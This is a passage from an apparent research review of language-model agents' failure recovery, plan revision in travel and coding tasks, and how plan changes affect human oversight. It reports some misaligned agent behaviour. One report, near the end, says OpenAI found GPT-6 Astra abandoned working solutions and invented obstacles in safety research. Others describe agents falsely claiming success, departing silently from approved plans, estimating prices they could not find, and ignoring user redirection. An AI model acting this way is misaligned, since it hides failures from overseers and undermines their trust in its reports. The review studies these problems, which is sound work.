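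Kraishan found that the reasoning and ordinary versions of the models recovered equally well. The reasoning versions changed their next action about 10 percentage points more often but reported problems about 9 points less often. This comparison may understate how often the reasoning versions noticed problems, because an agent that noticed a problem without mentioning it was counted as having missed it.

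Zhu, Ma and colleagues also measured how efficiently agents recover. For a successful run, the recovery cost is

1 − (fewest tool calls needed after the fault) / (tool calls made after the fault).

An agent that makes eight calls when four were enough has a cost of 0.5, and every failed run has a cost of 1. Most runs failed when a tool permanently returned wrong results, so their average cost of more than 0.7 doesn't show that agents wasted many calls.

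Larger models recovered from failures only slightly better than smaller ones. Among the six open models in ToolMaze, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a 17.9-point rise in success when tools worked, but only a 4.9-point rise in recovery. However, six models from different developers are a small sample, and size is only a rough guide to ability.

Recovery can also mean redoing a finished step. In 13 LEAF tasks where the researchers could track such losses, a later action undid a completed step in 36% of attempts by Opus 5.5 and about half of those by GPT-6 Astra and Sonnet 5.5. For example, closing a lid knocked blocks off their marks. The agents restored all the lost progress in only 10% to 32% of the affected attempts, depending on the model. PLANEX, the 1972 program that monitored a robot's plan, would have detected such a loss if its sensors picked it up, because it kept checking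 every fact the goal still needed.

Aghzal and colleagues tested web agents that chose between continuing and starting over, after a prompt asked whether the old plan was salvageable and why. This helped GPT-5 nano but helped Gemini 2.5 Flash little, and Gemini was also worse at carrying out plans. The study did not compare this choice with always continuing or always starting over, so it doesn't show whether the models chose well. The choice also depends on a second model's judgement of which subgoals are complete, which matched a human reviewer's in 41 of 50 cases. For example, if the second model wrongly marks a room as reserved, an agent that continues from there will never reserve it.

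Agents sometimes give up on problems they could solve. Göbel, Lorang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 three minutes for each of 102 block-stacking problems. In one version, the model wrote a complete plan, and if a checker rejected it, the model started over without being told why. In the other, the model carried out one action at a time in a simulator, saw the result, and could return to the start at any time.

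| Method | Problems solved | Tokens per solved problem |
|---|---|---|
| Complete plans | 65 (63.7%) | 44,705 |
| One action at a time | 68 (66.7%) | 254,796 |
| Classical planner | 87 (85.3%) | None |

The step-by-step agent solved only three more problems than the other version and used 5.7 times as many tokens per solution. Each problem was run once, so the three-problem difference could easily be due to chance. The step-by-step agent also stopped early on six problems that it judged unsolvable, but the other version solved four of them.

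General advice about recovery does not reliably help agents recover. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested agents on files and issues in GitLab, a platform for software projects, while some of their tools failed. In the main comparison, recovery advice changed success rates by −8.3, 0.0 and +1.1 percentage points relative to a neutral reminder. Gupta then revised the advice and tested it on six related tasks, where agents reached the right final state in 161 of 192 runs, compared with 142 with the neutral reminder. With the revised advice, GPT-4o mini improved, but the stronger Sol and Claude models were already completing every case that allowed recovery. The prompts supplied the text that agents had to write, so these tasks were easier to diagnose and complete than the traps in LEAF.

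### Why recovery fails

Göbel and colleagues suggest that their step-by-step agent did poorly because it lacked outside feedback. A programming agent learns from a failed test that its code is wrong, and often where. The simulator confirmed only that an action was possible and whether the goal had been reached, so the model had to judge its own progress. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. They propose that each simulator reply include an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal, which would test the explanation directly.

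The second level of feedback in LEAF comes close to that test because it told agents how far from the goal they had ended up. This raised GPT-6 Astra's success by 21 points and Opus 5.5's by 10, but did not help Sonnet 5.5. Telling agents the cause then added another 21 points for GPT-6 Astra and 40 for Opus. Missing feedback therefore seems to explain some of the failures, but agents gain little from a measurement they can't interpret.

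Another explanation is that errors left in the conversation lead the agent to repeat them. Woo and colleagues cite an experiment with small models, of at most 1.7 billion parameters, in which a record of a failed call raised the probability of repeating it from 6% to 54%. But retrying from a clean conversation led to the most repeats. In their own tests of 13 open models, removing the failed call made Llama models much worse at deciding when to stop. Keeping the call and adding a message about the error avoided this. That method raised success after explicit errors in ToolMaze by 14.2 points for models with 7–8 billion parameters and 10.5 points for models with 32–70 billion, but had no measurable effect on Kraishan's tasks.

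Xie and colleagues studied the same question with a much stronger model, Opus 5.5. They used three versions of each of the 34 tasks in which the scene resets after a failure. The model had failed its first attempt at 57 of these 102 versions, and it got up to two more attempts at each of those 57 with different parts of its history.

| What the agent could see from earlier attempts | Failed versions later solved, of 57 |
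|---|---|
| Nothing | 14 |
| Camera images and results | 22 |
| Camera images, results and the robot's status reports | 29 |
| Everything, including its own commands and reasoning | 36 |

A record of its errors clearly helped this model more than it hurt. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, so it is less certain that the agent's own commands and reasoning helped. The test covers only separate attempts, so earlier errors could still mislead an agent within a single attempt, as when Opus decided that the cube had reached the bottom of the box and built on that mistake.

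Agents may also fail to restore lost progress because they mark a subgoal as complete and never check it again. The LEAF logs support this explanation, since agents moved on to the remaining objects after completing a subgoal and seldom rechecked it. Xie and colleagues then prompted the agent to recheck every completed subgoal after each new one, test its assumptions with small, reversible movements, investigate anomalies, and change at least one important choice after a failed attempt. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the share of cases in which the agent restored its lost progress rose from 25% to 60%, success within three attempts rose from 75% to 90%, and false claims of success fell from 22% to 14%. The researchers tested these rules only as a package, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from rechecking.

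Rechecking also works only if the check can reveal the problem. In the tasks where agents most often made false claims, telling Opus 5.5 to verify every goal condition raised its success rate from 0% to just 13%, compared with 88% when it knew the cause. Looking again at a transparent lid reveals little, but pushing down on it with an empty gripper shows that something is in the way. Similarly, an agent learns nothing new by rereading the booking site's success message, but it can open the booking and see that the flight is in June.

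## What language-model planners keep when they revise an accepted plan

Once an agent has noticed a failure and found its cause, it still has to decide how much of the plan to change. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, made the most direct comparison so far. They disrupted accepted travel itineraries in 700 test cases and had three kinds of program revise them:

- **Replanning from scratch.** A language model reads the traveller's request and extracts the requirements. Z3, a constraint solver, then looks for any itinerary that meets them with what is still available. The accepted itinerary plays no part.
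- **Hierarchical repair.** IPyHOPPER, which tries other methods for the task that failed, works on a task hierarchy rebuilt from the accepted itinerary. It uses no language model.
- **Local editing.** A language model receives the accepted itinerary and adds, replaces or deletes single items. Everything else stays as it was.

In 500 cases, one flight, hotel or attraction became unavailable. In 125 of these, the traveller had insisted on the hotel that became unavailable, so the correct answer was that no trip was possible. In the other 200 cases, two or three items became unavailable at once, and a solution always existed.

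Yuan and colleagues measure stability by dividing an itinerary into slots: the flight on each route, the hotel and rental car in each city, the city for each day, and the set of attractions for each day. They report the share of slots that stay the same and the number of edits. Swapping one attraction for another counts as one edit, whereas the action-set distance would count it as two changes.

| Program and language model | Success, one disruption (%) | Edits | Slots kept (%) | Success, several disruptions (%) | Edits | Slots kept (%) |
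|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replanning, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.0 | 6.6 | 65 | 93.0 | 9.1 | 57 |
| Replanning, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 84.6 | 6.6 | 65 | 85.5 | 9.1 | 57 |
| Replanning, Qwen 3.8 Flash | 91.0 | 6.6 | 65 | 84.0 | 9.0 | 57 |
| Hierarchical repair | 96.8 | 1.0 | 93 | 89.0 | 2.2 | 87 |
| Local editing, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.8 | 1.0 | 93 | 67.0 | 2.1 | 86 |
| Local editing, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.6 | 1.0 | 92 | 75.5 | 2.2 | 87 |
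| Local editing, Qwen 3.8 Flash | 67.0 | 1.0 | 92 | 67.0 | 2.2 | 86 |

With one disruption, the best replanner and hierarchical repair differed by only one case out of 500. The choice of language model made a bigger difference, and replanning with DeepSeek did worse partly because it identified only 85 of the 125 impossible requests. Local editing kept as much of the original plan as hierarchical repair but had trouble with several disruptions at once. When a flight, a hotel and an attraction all became unavailable, local editing with Gemini fixed 19 of 50 itineraries, compared with 41 for hierarchical repair and 46 for replanning with Gemini.

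Local editing also used the most tokens. The replanner made one model call per case and used about 900 to 1,600 tokens on average, while the editor used about 19,000 to 68,000. With the same language model, changing one to three items took 17 to 42 times as many tokens as making a new itinerary. One likely reason is that the replanner leaves the choice of flights and hotels to the solver.

IPyHOPPER used no tokens and typically took about two seconds. But with several disruptions, it reached its five-minute limit in 12 of 200 cases, accounting for more than half of its 22 failures.

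The replanner's high success rate also depends on the solver. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark that supplied the material for these cases, tested 15 language-model agents on planning trips with search tools but no solver. The best agent, GPT-5.6, produced a fully valid itinerary for 46.2% of the solvable requests.

### Why the replanner changed so much

Nothing in the replanner's instructions favoured the old itinerary, so Z3 could return any valid one. The number of edits was almost the same with all three language models because the model only reads the request and the solver chooses the trip. A penalty for changes, like the one in Tewari's threshold model, would have favoured keeping old bookings. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a planner ignores the accepted itinerary, but not how many changes would remain if the solver were set to minimise them.

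The two repair programs, however, were set up to change little. IPyHOPPER considered replacements only for the disrupted slots, and the editor changed only the items it selected. Each disruption forces at least one edit, because the unavailable item must be replaced or removed. IPyHOPPER's 178 successful repairs of multiple disruptions involved 397 disruptions, or 2.23 per case, exactly matching its average number of edits. The two figures also match exactly for the editor with each of its three language models. So every successful repair in this group replaced or removed the unavailable items and changed nothing else. If a trip needed a wider change, such as a different hotel because the new flight landed too late, neither program found it.

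Yuan and colleagues measured stability only on successful revisions, but a failed repair leaves the traveller with no working itinerary. If a failure counts as keeping nothing, hierarchical repair kept 77% of slots on average when there were several disruptions, local editing kept 58% to 65%, and replanning kept 48% to 53%. With Gemini, counting failures this way shrinks local editing's lead over replanning from 29 percentage points to less than 5.

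Hierarchical repair made fewer edits even on disruptions that both programs solved, so its advantage does not come from solving easier cases. On the 346 single disruptions that both solved, IPyHOPPER averaged 1.0 edits and the replanner with Gemini averaged 6.8. On the 167 multiple disruptions that both solved, the averages were 2.2 and 9.1. Yuan and colleagues do not attribute the differences to the type of revision alone, because the programs also differed in the options they could consider, the feedback they received and the number of attempts they had.

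### Starting from the old itinerary

A planner can also reuse its earlier decisions without a separate repair algorithm. In *When Local Guarantees Do Not Compose*, the November 2026 study in which 81% of an itinerary stayed the same after an attraction closed, the system stores every decision behind a plan. After a change, any component whose inputs haven't changed returns its old decision. This is called a warm start. The components that plan the itinerary, the bookings and the packing are ordinary programs, and a language model only interprets requests and words the answers.

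When an attraction closes, the system fills the empty time slot with the most popular open attraction that fits and leaves the other visits in place. Without a warm start, the itinerary planner arranges the whole trip again, and nothing requires it to keep its earlier choices. It kept only 35% of the itinerary.

After a budget cut or the addition of a traveller, a warm start from the old plan produced the same plan as replanning from scratch. Sightseeing, flights and hotels share one budget, so if the old plan no longer fits, the system reopens all of these decisions and searches for the best affordable combination. The old choices do not influence this search, and the planners are deterministic, so both methods produce the same result. A warm start preserves only the decisions that a change does not affect. Packing, for example, uses none of the budget, and the packing list changed after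 at most 9% of budget cuts.

The researchers also tried an explicit preference for the old plan. Among plans within 0.05 of the best score on a quality scale from 0 to 1, the system chose the one most like the original. It kept 68.0% of the previous plan, compared with 66.8% when it replanned from scratch. An exhaustive search for the most similar plan within the same tolerance kept 69.7%, so little more could have been kept. The preference also raised the average loss of quality from 0.011 to 0.021. The gain was small partly because the joint search considered only one set of bookings for each itinerary, which left it few similar plans to choose from.

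### Similar plans that don't fix the problem

In *TripTide*, Karmakar, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2025) had three older language models directly revise itineraries for 1,000 trips of three, five or seven days. Each disruption affected a single activity, a whole day or the whole trip. Half the travellers were "Plan-Bound", meaning they accepted changes only as wide as the disruption. The table shows results for two of the models. The change in order is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn a day's original list of places into the revised one, divided by the length of the longer list.

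| Model and trip length | Disruption dealt with (%) | Change in order (%) | Passed all checks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 3 days | 89.5 | 10.9 | 29.4 |
| GPT-4o, 5 days | 81.8 | 1.9 | 42.0 |
| GPT-4o, 7 days | 79.8 | 5.6 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 3 days | 97.7 | 56.3 | 30.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 5 days | 82.0 | 28.5 | 29.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 7 days | 88.7 | 24.0 | 16.3 |

GPT-4o's plans look very stable, but a model that returned the old itinerary unchanged would get a perfect score for order. GPT-4o failed to deal with 10% to 20% of the disruptions, and most of its plans broke some constraint. Experts who reviewed 100 revisions found cosmetic fixes, such as a hotel with a new name but the same fault, and replacement venues that were also closed at the planned time. They also found changes that the disruption did not require, especially in five-day trips.

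(Karmakar and colleagues also report an 82% change in order for GPT-4o when a disruption affected a single activity. This does not fit the table. Such disruptions make up 385 of the 1,000 trips, so the overall average would have to exceed 30%, but the table implies about 6%.)

Two other measures in TripTide compare only averages. One compares the average distance from each place to public transport before and after the revision, so an itinerary of entirely different places can score perfectly. In one example, a Plan-Bound traveller's waterfront attraction in San Diego closes. The revised plan replaces the attraction and also books a flight home that leaves an hour later. Karmakar and colleagues present this as a case of good stability because the new places are about as close to public transport as the old ones, although the later flight would affect anyone meeting the traveller at the airport.

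In *iTIMO*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could undo a bad change. They took real itineraries from Toronto, Melbourne and Florence and had a language model spoil each one by adding, replacing or deleting a place. Other models then had to restore the original, with a hint about what was wrong, such as the distances between stops. When the repair required choosing a place, they picked from five candidates. Yuan and colleagues based their local editor on this task.

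The table gives the results for Florence, the largest set. The first number is the percentage of cases in which the model restored the original. The number in brackets is the percentage in which its edit changed the properties named in the hint and no others.

| Model | Add a missing place | Replace a wrong place | Delete an extra place |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8 (32) | 7 (13) | 42 (49) |
| o4-mini | 26 (70) | 36 (40) | 51 (61) |
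| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the task | 27 (68) | 57 (64) | 73 (79) |

In iTIMO, deleting was easiest because the model only had to find the faulty item. When adding a place, o4-mini often made an edit that fitted the hint but did not restore the original itinerary. That is an error if the aim is to recover the original, but a traveller might be happy with the result. After a real disruption, the original plan is no longer available. iTIMO therefore measures how well models recover a known itinerary more than how well they handle a disruption such as a cancelled flight.

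### Whether anyone relied on what survived

Yuan and colleagues call every slot a commitment, but nobody else relied on any of the slots in these tests. TREK's flights, hotels and attractions are synthetic, and its travellers are combinations of 13 types, such as families with children. Its records have no field for a meeting with a colleague, which another person would rely on.

The slots also leave out the time of each attraction visit, which other people often rely on. Yuan and colleagues compare the set of attractions for each day, so moving a museum visit from 14:00 to 10:00 on the same day counts as no change. If Ana had agreed to meet the traveller there at 14:00, she would miss the traveller even though the revision kept every slot. Conversely, a new hotel counts as an edit even if the old booking was free to cancel and nobody else knew about it.

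An agent that doesn't know who relies on what still has a reason to keep slots. If someone relied on one slot chosen at random, the chance that a revision left it unchanged would equal the share of slots kept. After a single disruption, that would be 93% for a successful hierarchical repair and 65% for a new itinerary. But people don't rely on slots at random, and a disruption may hit the slot that matters. In the trials by Babli and colleagues, where a second agent depended on the first one's plan, ordinary stability repair protected the second agent barely better than replanning did. Keeping slots is a reasonable default for an agent that can't ask, but it is much less useful than knowing about a specific dependency, such as Ana's train.

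*Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring commitments. Its benchmark has 153 planning conversations in which the traveller's needs or the conditions change. For every turn, it stores the earlier requirements that must still hold, and it scores the new plan separately on meeting the latest request and on satisfying those requirements. A revision can therefore change every hotel without a penalty if the requirements allow it. Of the 18 models tested, Gemma 4 31B was best at meeting new requests and Gemini 3.1 Pro was best at preserving old requirements, so the two abilities don't always go together.

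The stored requirements are the traveller's own. The same format could record a promise to another person, such as the 14:00 meeting with Ana, but none of these benchmarks includes a second person whose plans could fail.

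## Whether plan changes make agents harder to predict and oversee

Ana relies on the meeting, but other people may rely on the plan itself. The traveller's employer may have approved the itinerary, or the traveller may be checking the agent's progress against it. One argument for keeping plans stable is that frequent changes weaken this kind of oversight:

1. A person approves a plan, or watches an agent follow it.
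2. The plan changes.
3. The approval no longer covers what the agent does.
4. Someone has to check the new plan, which takes attention. If this happens often, people check less carefully or stop checking.

Saetti and Scala use a version of this argument to explain why plan stability matters. They say that people who have put a lot of effort into validating a plan can follow a similar plan more easily. But they tested only planning programs. Studies of people who use language-model agents now provide evidence on parts of the argument.

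### How much an approval covers

The argument assumes that people considered the original plan carefully before approving it. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *Waypoint*, interviewed 10 software practitioners about the plans that coding agents write for them. Six said they skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or simply accepted them. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the work later or expected to inspect the result. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line.

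Even people who are asked to judge a plan can miss its flaws. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked on six simulated everyday tasks with an agent that used GPT-3.5 Turbo, now an old model. Some could edit the agent's plan before the agent carried it out, and others had to accept it. The table compares the two groups that could not intervene once the agent had started. The quality scale runs from 1 to 5.

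| Task | Original plan | Plan quality, unedited | Plan quality, after editing | Correct outcomes, unedited (%) | Correct outcomes, after editing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0 | 10 |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78 | 66 |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 3.0 | 2.7 | 44 | 36 |
| Set alarms | Correct | 5.0 | 4.3 | 95 | 75 |
| Book flights | Correct | 5.0 | 4.6 | 98 | 92 |
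| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 5.0 | 4.7 | 6 | 3 |

Editing slightly improved the worst plan and made all three correct plans worse. Across the whole study, editing significantly changed the share of correct outcomes in only two tasks, raising it in the currency task and lowering it in the alarms task.

Participants also said whether they trusted each plan. Depending on the task, 79% to 97% of those who could not edit the plans trusted the flawed ones. Whether or not they could edit, participants trusted a correct plan or distrusted a flawed one only about half the time. Editing made the work more mentally demanding and more frustrating. Current models write much better plans than GPT-3.5 Turbo did, but people may be no better at spotting the flawed ones.

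Instead of approving an agent's plan, a person can watch the agent work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents while they work, because reviewing outputs misses some errors and nobody can test every situation in advance. But few people seem to do this. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from the researchers' own company, Microsoft. These developers rarely watched their agents work, and those who did mostly glanced at the logs. The researchers suspect this was because the developers handed over small tasks that the agent finished quickly, a reason that applies less to agents that work for hours.

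A record of the agent's steps can also be falsely reassuring. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to judge answers produced by a web-browsing agent. They recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The displays came with different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain part of the gap. But people often said they accepted wrong answers because the agent's process looked reasonable.

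The researchers then built a new interface around requirements and assumptions and tested it with 12 people. The participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error.

A plan change therefore weakens oversight less than the argument implies if the first approval was a formality, and more if somebody actually read the plan, as an employer might before paying for a trip.

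### Whether the written plan predicts what the agent does

The argument also depends on the agent doing what its plan describes until the plan changes. Five of the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues treated the plan as a faithful account of the work when they reviewed an agent's code, and they judged the output partly by how good the plan looked.

For the trip to Japan, every unedited plan was correct, but only 6% of the fully automatic runs succeeded, because the agent usually picked an itinerary that did not match the request.

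Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, tested the assumption on a much larger scale. They analysed 21,120 attempts by a programming agent to fix reported software bugs. The agent ran on GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 or Devstral-small. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch with tests.

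They scored how closely each attempt followed the plan. The score combines three fractions, shown here for an agent that finds the code, patches it and submits the patch without any tests.

| Part of the score | How it is calculated | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Planned phases that took place / planned phases | 2/4 |
| Order | Longest run of phases that first occurred in the planned order / planned phases | 2/4 |
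| Fidelity | Planned phases / all phases that were planned or took place | 4/4 |

The phases in the longest run don't have to be next to each other. The overall score is the cube root of the product, so this agent gets (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)<sup>1/3</sup> ≈ 0.63. An agent that follows the plan exactly gets 1.

The models varied a lot in how closely they followed the plan. Devstral-small usually went through the four phases in order but added others. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction test on easy bugs and kept closer to the plan on hard ones. The two DeepSeek models often left out phases or changed their order.

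An agent can score high without following the plan, because the plan may match what the model would have done anyway. When Liu and colleagues removed the plan, Devstral-small still mostly went through the same phases. They then gave the agents a plan that put the patch before the reproduction test. An agent that ignored this change and kept the usual order would score 0.75 for order. Devstral-small averaged 0.75 on the bugs it fixed and 0.71 on the others. Someone who read the new plan would therefore have wrongly predicted what this agent would do first.

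The plan did influence the agents somewhat. When it left out the reproduction test, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini wrote such tests less consistently than with no plan. Repeating the standard plan every five steps reduced departures from it and helped the agents fix more bugs. This fits the explanation that a plan loses influence as the conversation grows.

These results are limited evidence about approved plans because the researchers supplied the same general plan for every bug, whereas a person usually approves a specific plan the agent wrote for the task. The models are also older and weaker than the leading ones of late 2026.

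Felder and colleagues studied the more realistic case with newer models. Sixteen developers each planned two new features for Karakeep, an app for saving bookmarks. They planned one with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex, and the other with Waypoint, a tool that displays the plan's assumptions, decisions and completion tests separately. The agents then carried out all 32 accepted plans with nobody present.

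Every result passed the researchers' tests of the required features. But the developers had also added their own requests to the plans, and the agents fulfilled only 42 of the 51 that the researchers could assess. They fulfilled 11 of 18 with the ordinary plan modes and 31 of 33 with Waypoint.

In one of the failures, a developer wanted to avoid changing 83 places in the code one by one, so the accepted plan included a shared component to handle them all. The agent built the component but used it in one place and added separate filters across 34 files. The written plan had not changed, so the action-set distance between its approved and final versions would have been zero.

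Waypoint's better result may come from its instructions, which tell the agent to check each completion test and record the evidence. Six of the seven requests missed under the ordinary plan modes concerned tests, final checks or delivering the work in stages. The developers also made different requests in the two conditions, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. Both results still suggest that an overseer should compare the work with the plan, whether or not the plan has changed.

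### Asking for approval again

Felder and colleagues describe similar plan modes in three widely used coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The agent reads the code without changing it and drafts a plan, which the developer can ask it to revise before work begins. The developer's approval applies to the last version they saw. If the agent later discovers that the plan won't work, what it does next depends on whether it treats its new approach as a new plan or as a detail of the old one.

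Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) describe *Magentic-UI*, a Microsoft research prototype for web tasks. Its plan is a list of steps in ordinary language, which the user can edit, regenerate or accept. While the agents work, a coordinating model regularly checks whether the plan needs to change. If it does, the system returns to planning and asks the user to approve the new version.

This closes the gap in the third step of the argument, but it can produce many requests for approval. In tests without users, Magentic-UI replanned in 52.9% of tasks in WebGames, a set of difficult browser puzzles. At that rate, a user would have to approve at least one new plan in more than half the tasks. WebGames is an extreme case, because the agent keeps trying until it finds a password that proves success.

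*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024), a system for scientific researchers, puts the plan in a shared document. The researcher and the agent take turns planning and carrying out steps, so there is no single approval that a later change could make obsolete. But this only works if the person stays involved throughout, which someone who delegates a trip to an agent is trying to avoid.

Felder and colleagues propose a middle course for agents that work alone. The person approves a particular proposal, including its scope, its assumptions and the evidence for them, and must approve it again if any of these change. For the trip, the employer could approve "meet Ana at 14:00 on Tuesday for at most €500". The agent could then switch from F1 to F2 without new approval if the price stayed within the limit, but it would need approval to move the meeting to Wednesday.

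An agent can also review its own changes before it reports to the user. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a system in which tool failures and important adjustments to the work trigger such a review. The agent then continues, corrects its work, asks the user a question or qualifies its conclusion. Self-review saves the user time, but it depends on the agent describing its reasons accurately. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model had abandoned working solutions and invented obstacles in some safety research, so an overseer also needs to check the stated reasons for a change.

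### The cost of checking again

Interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that repeated checking is burdensome. When a developer asked an agent to fix one problem, the agent sometimes made unnecessary changes elsewhere. Developers therefore felt they had to review all the code again, not just the fix. One said that after each new version "you have to review it again".

The time it takes to review a revision thus depends on which changes the reviewer can rule out. An employer that knows only the flight has changed can read one line, but if the agent may also have changed the hotel, the employer has to read the whole plan, even when it is almost identical to the old one. This weakens Saetti and Scala's argument for similar plans, because a similar plan saves the reviewer little time unless the reviewer can see where it differs.

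Mozannar and colleagues asked 12 people to use Magentic-UI to supervise three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes and comparing aquarium prices. Three of them wanted the system to show more clearly what had changed in a plan. Three, including one of the same people, found it excessive to approve a new plan after requesting the change themselves. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also report that users wanted clearer changes, but their first study seems to describe the same 12 people, so it is not independent support.

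The same sessions show how easily a supervisor can miss a change of approach. In six of the 12 completed attempts, the agent could not find the aquarium's price for children and estimated one instead. Only three of those six users noticed.

Too many requests can also make people careless. One practitioner interviewed by Felder and colleagues described learning from repeated confirmations to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes" instead of discussing the plan. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) similarly warns that people review less well when requests are too frequent or come under time pressure. Felder and colleagues also cite a long-term study in which developers who saw more code changes from agents approved more of them and commented less on individual lines. The developers may have become careless, but they may also have learned when to trust the agents, or the agents may have improved.

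The experiment with 16 developers shows that oversight depends on more than the number of revisions. The developers asked for 21 rounds of revision in each condition, but reviewing and revising a plan took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 minutes with the ordinary plan modes. The longer reviews were also more detailed, with 83 separate requests or comments using Waypoint and 54 without it. The developers felt more in control with Waypoint but did no better on a quiz about the code and the plan.

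None of these studies varied how often an agent changed its plan and then measured how many of its mistakes people caught. He and colleagues varied whether people could intervene, and the Waypoint and Magentic-UI researchers varied or observed how people reviewed an agent's work. The claim that frequent replanning weakens oversight is plausible, but the support for it comes from interviews and studies of related problems.

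Researchers could test this directly with a fairly simple experiment. They could give reviewers several versions of the same task, with the same first plan, final plan and planted errors, and vary only the number of revisions in between. Repeating the test with an interface that highlights every change would show whether the problem is the revisions themselves or the effort of finding them. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists suitable measures: how many problems people detect, how well they intervene, how much time and mental effort this takes, and whether the task recovers.

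### When stability makes oversight worse

A plan that never changes is easy to follow even when it is wrong. The standard plan in the study by Liu and colleagues helped all four models overall, but it caused failures on some bugs. The plan required a reproduction test, and the agents wrote a faulty one, then kept changing the patch without getting it to pass. Without the plan, the same models skipped the test and fixed the bug. After allowing for random variation between runs, the researchers counted 31 cases across the four models in which a model fixed the bug only without the plan. Some models may have remembered the correct patch from training, so these cases may not all show that dropping the plan was good judgement.

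A plan that left out an important phase did more harm than having no plan at all. An agent that follows such a plan faithfully is more predictable, but the person overseeing it mainly needs to find out that the plan is bad.

The size of a change is also a poor guide to how much attention it deserves. In the currency task from *Plan-Then-Execute*, the user wanted two exchanges, and the agent's plan put both in one step. The agent could perform only one action per step, so it always left one out. The task could not succeed without a small edit that split the step in two. A much larger change, such as replacing every errand planned for a traveller's free afternoon, could affect no one.

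Some dangerous changes never appear in the plan. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a tool call. If the plan is "book F2" and the agent enters the wrong month, the booking is useless even though the plan has not changed.

One answer is to base approval on what an action could do. Magentic-UI does this in addition to having users approve plans. Its developers label each kind of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The system requires the user's approval for actions that are always irreversible, allows those that never are, and uses a language model to decide about the rest. Users liked being asked about payments, but half of them saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping basket.

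*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends a similar approach for long tasks, where people cannot approve every action. People should make decisions at set points that depend on how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is, and there may be fewer of these points for an agent that has proved reliable. For the trip, the agent could compare flights and rearrange the bus journey on its own, but would ask before buying a non-refundable ticket or moving the meeting.

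Finally, an agent must drop its plan when a person tells it to. Some users of Magentic-UI complained that it did not incorporate their changes. One said it seemed to have "a set idea of what it wanted to do". A developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues had given up redirecting agents mid-task and would instead stop them, rewrite the prompt and start again.

A penalty for changing the plan could make this worse if the designer applied it to every change, because the agent would then weigh the person's instruction against the penalty. The penalty should apply only to changes the agent makes on its own initiative. If the employer cancels the trip, the agent should stop booking at once, however much of the approved plan is left, and tell Ana before she boards her train.
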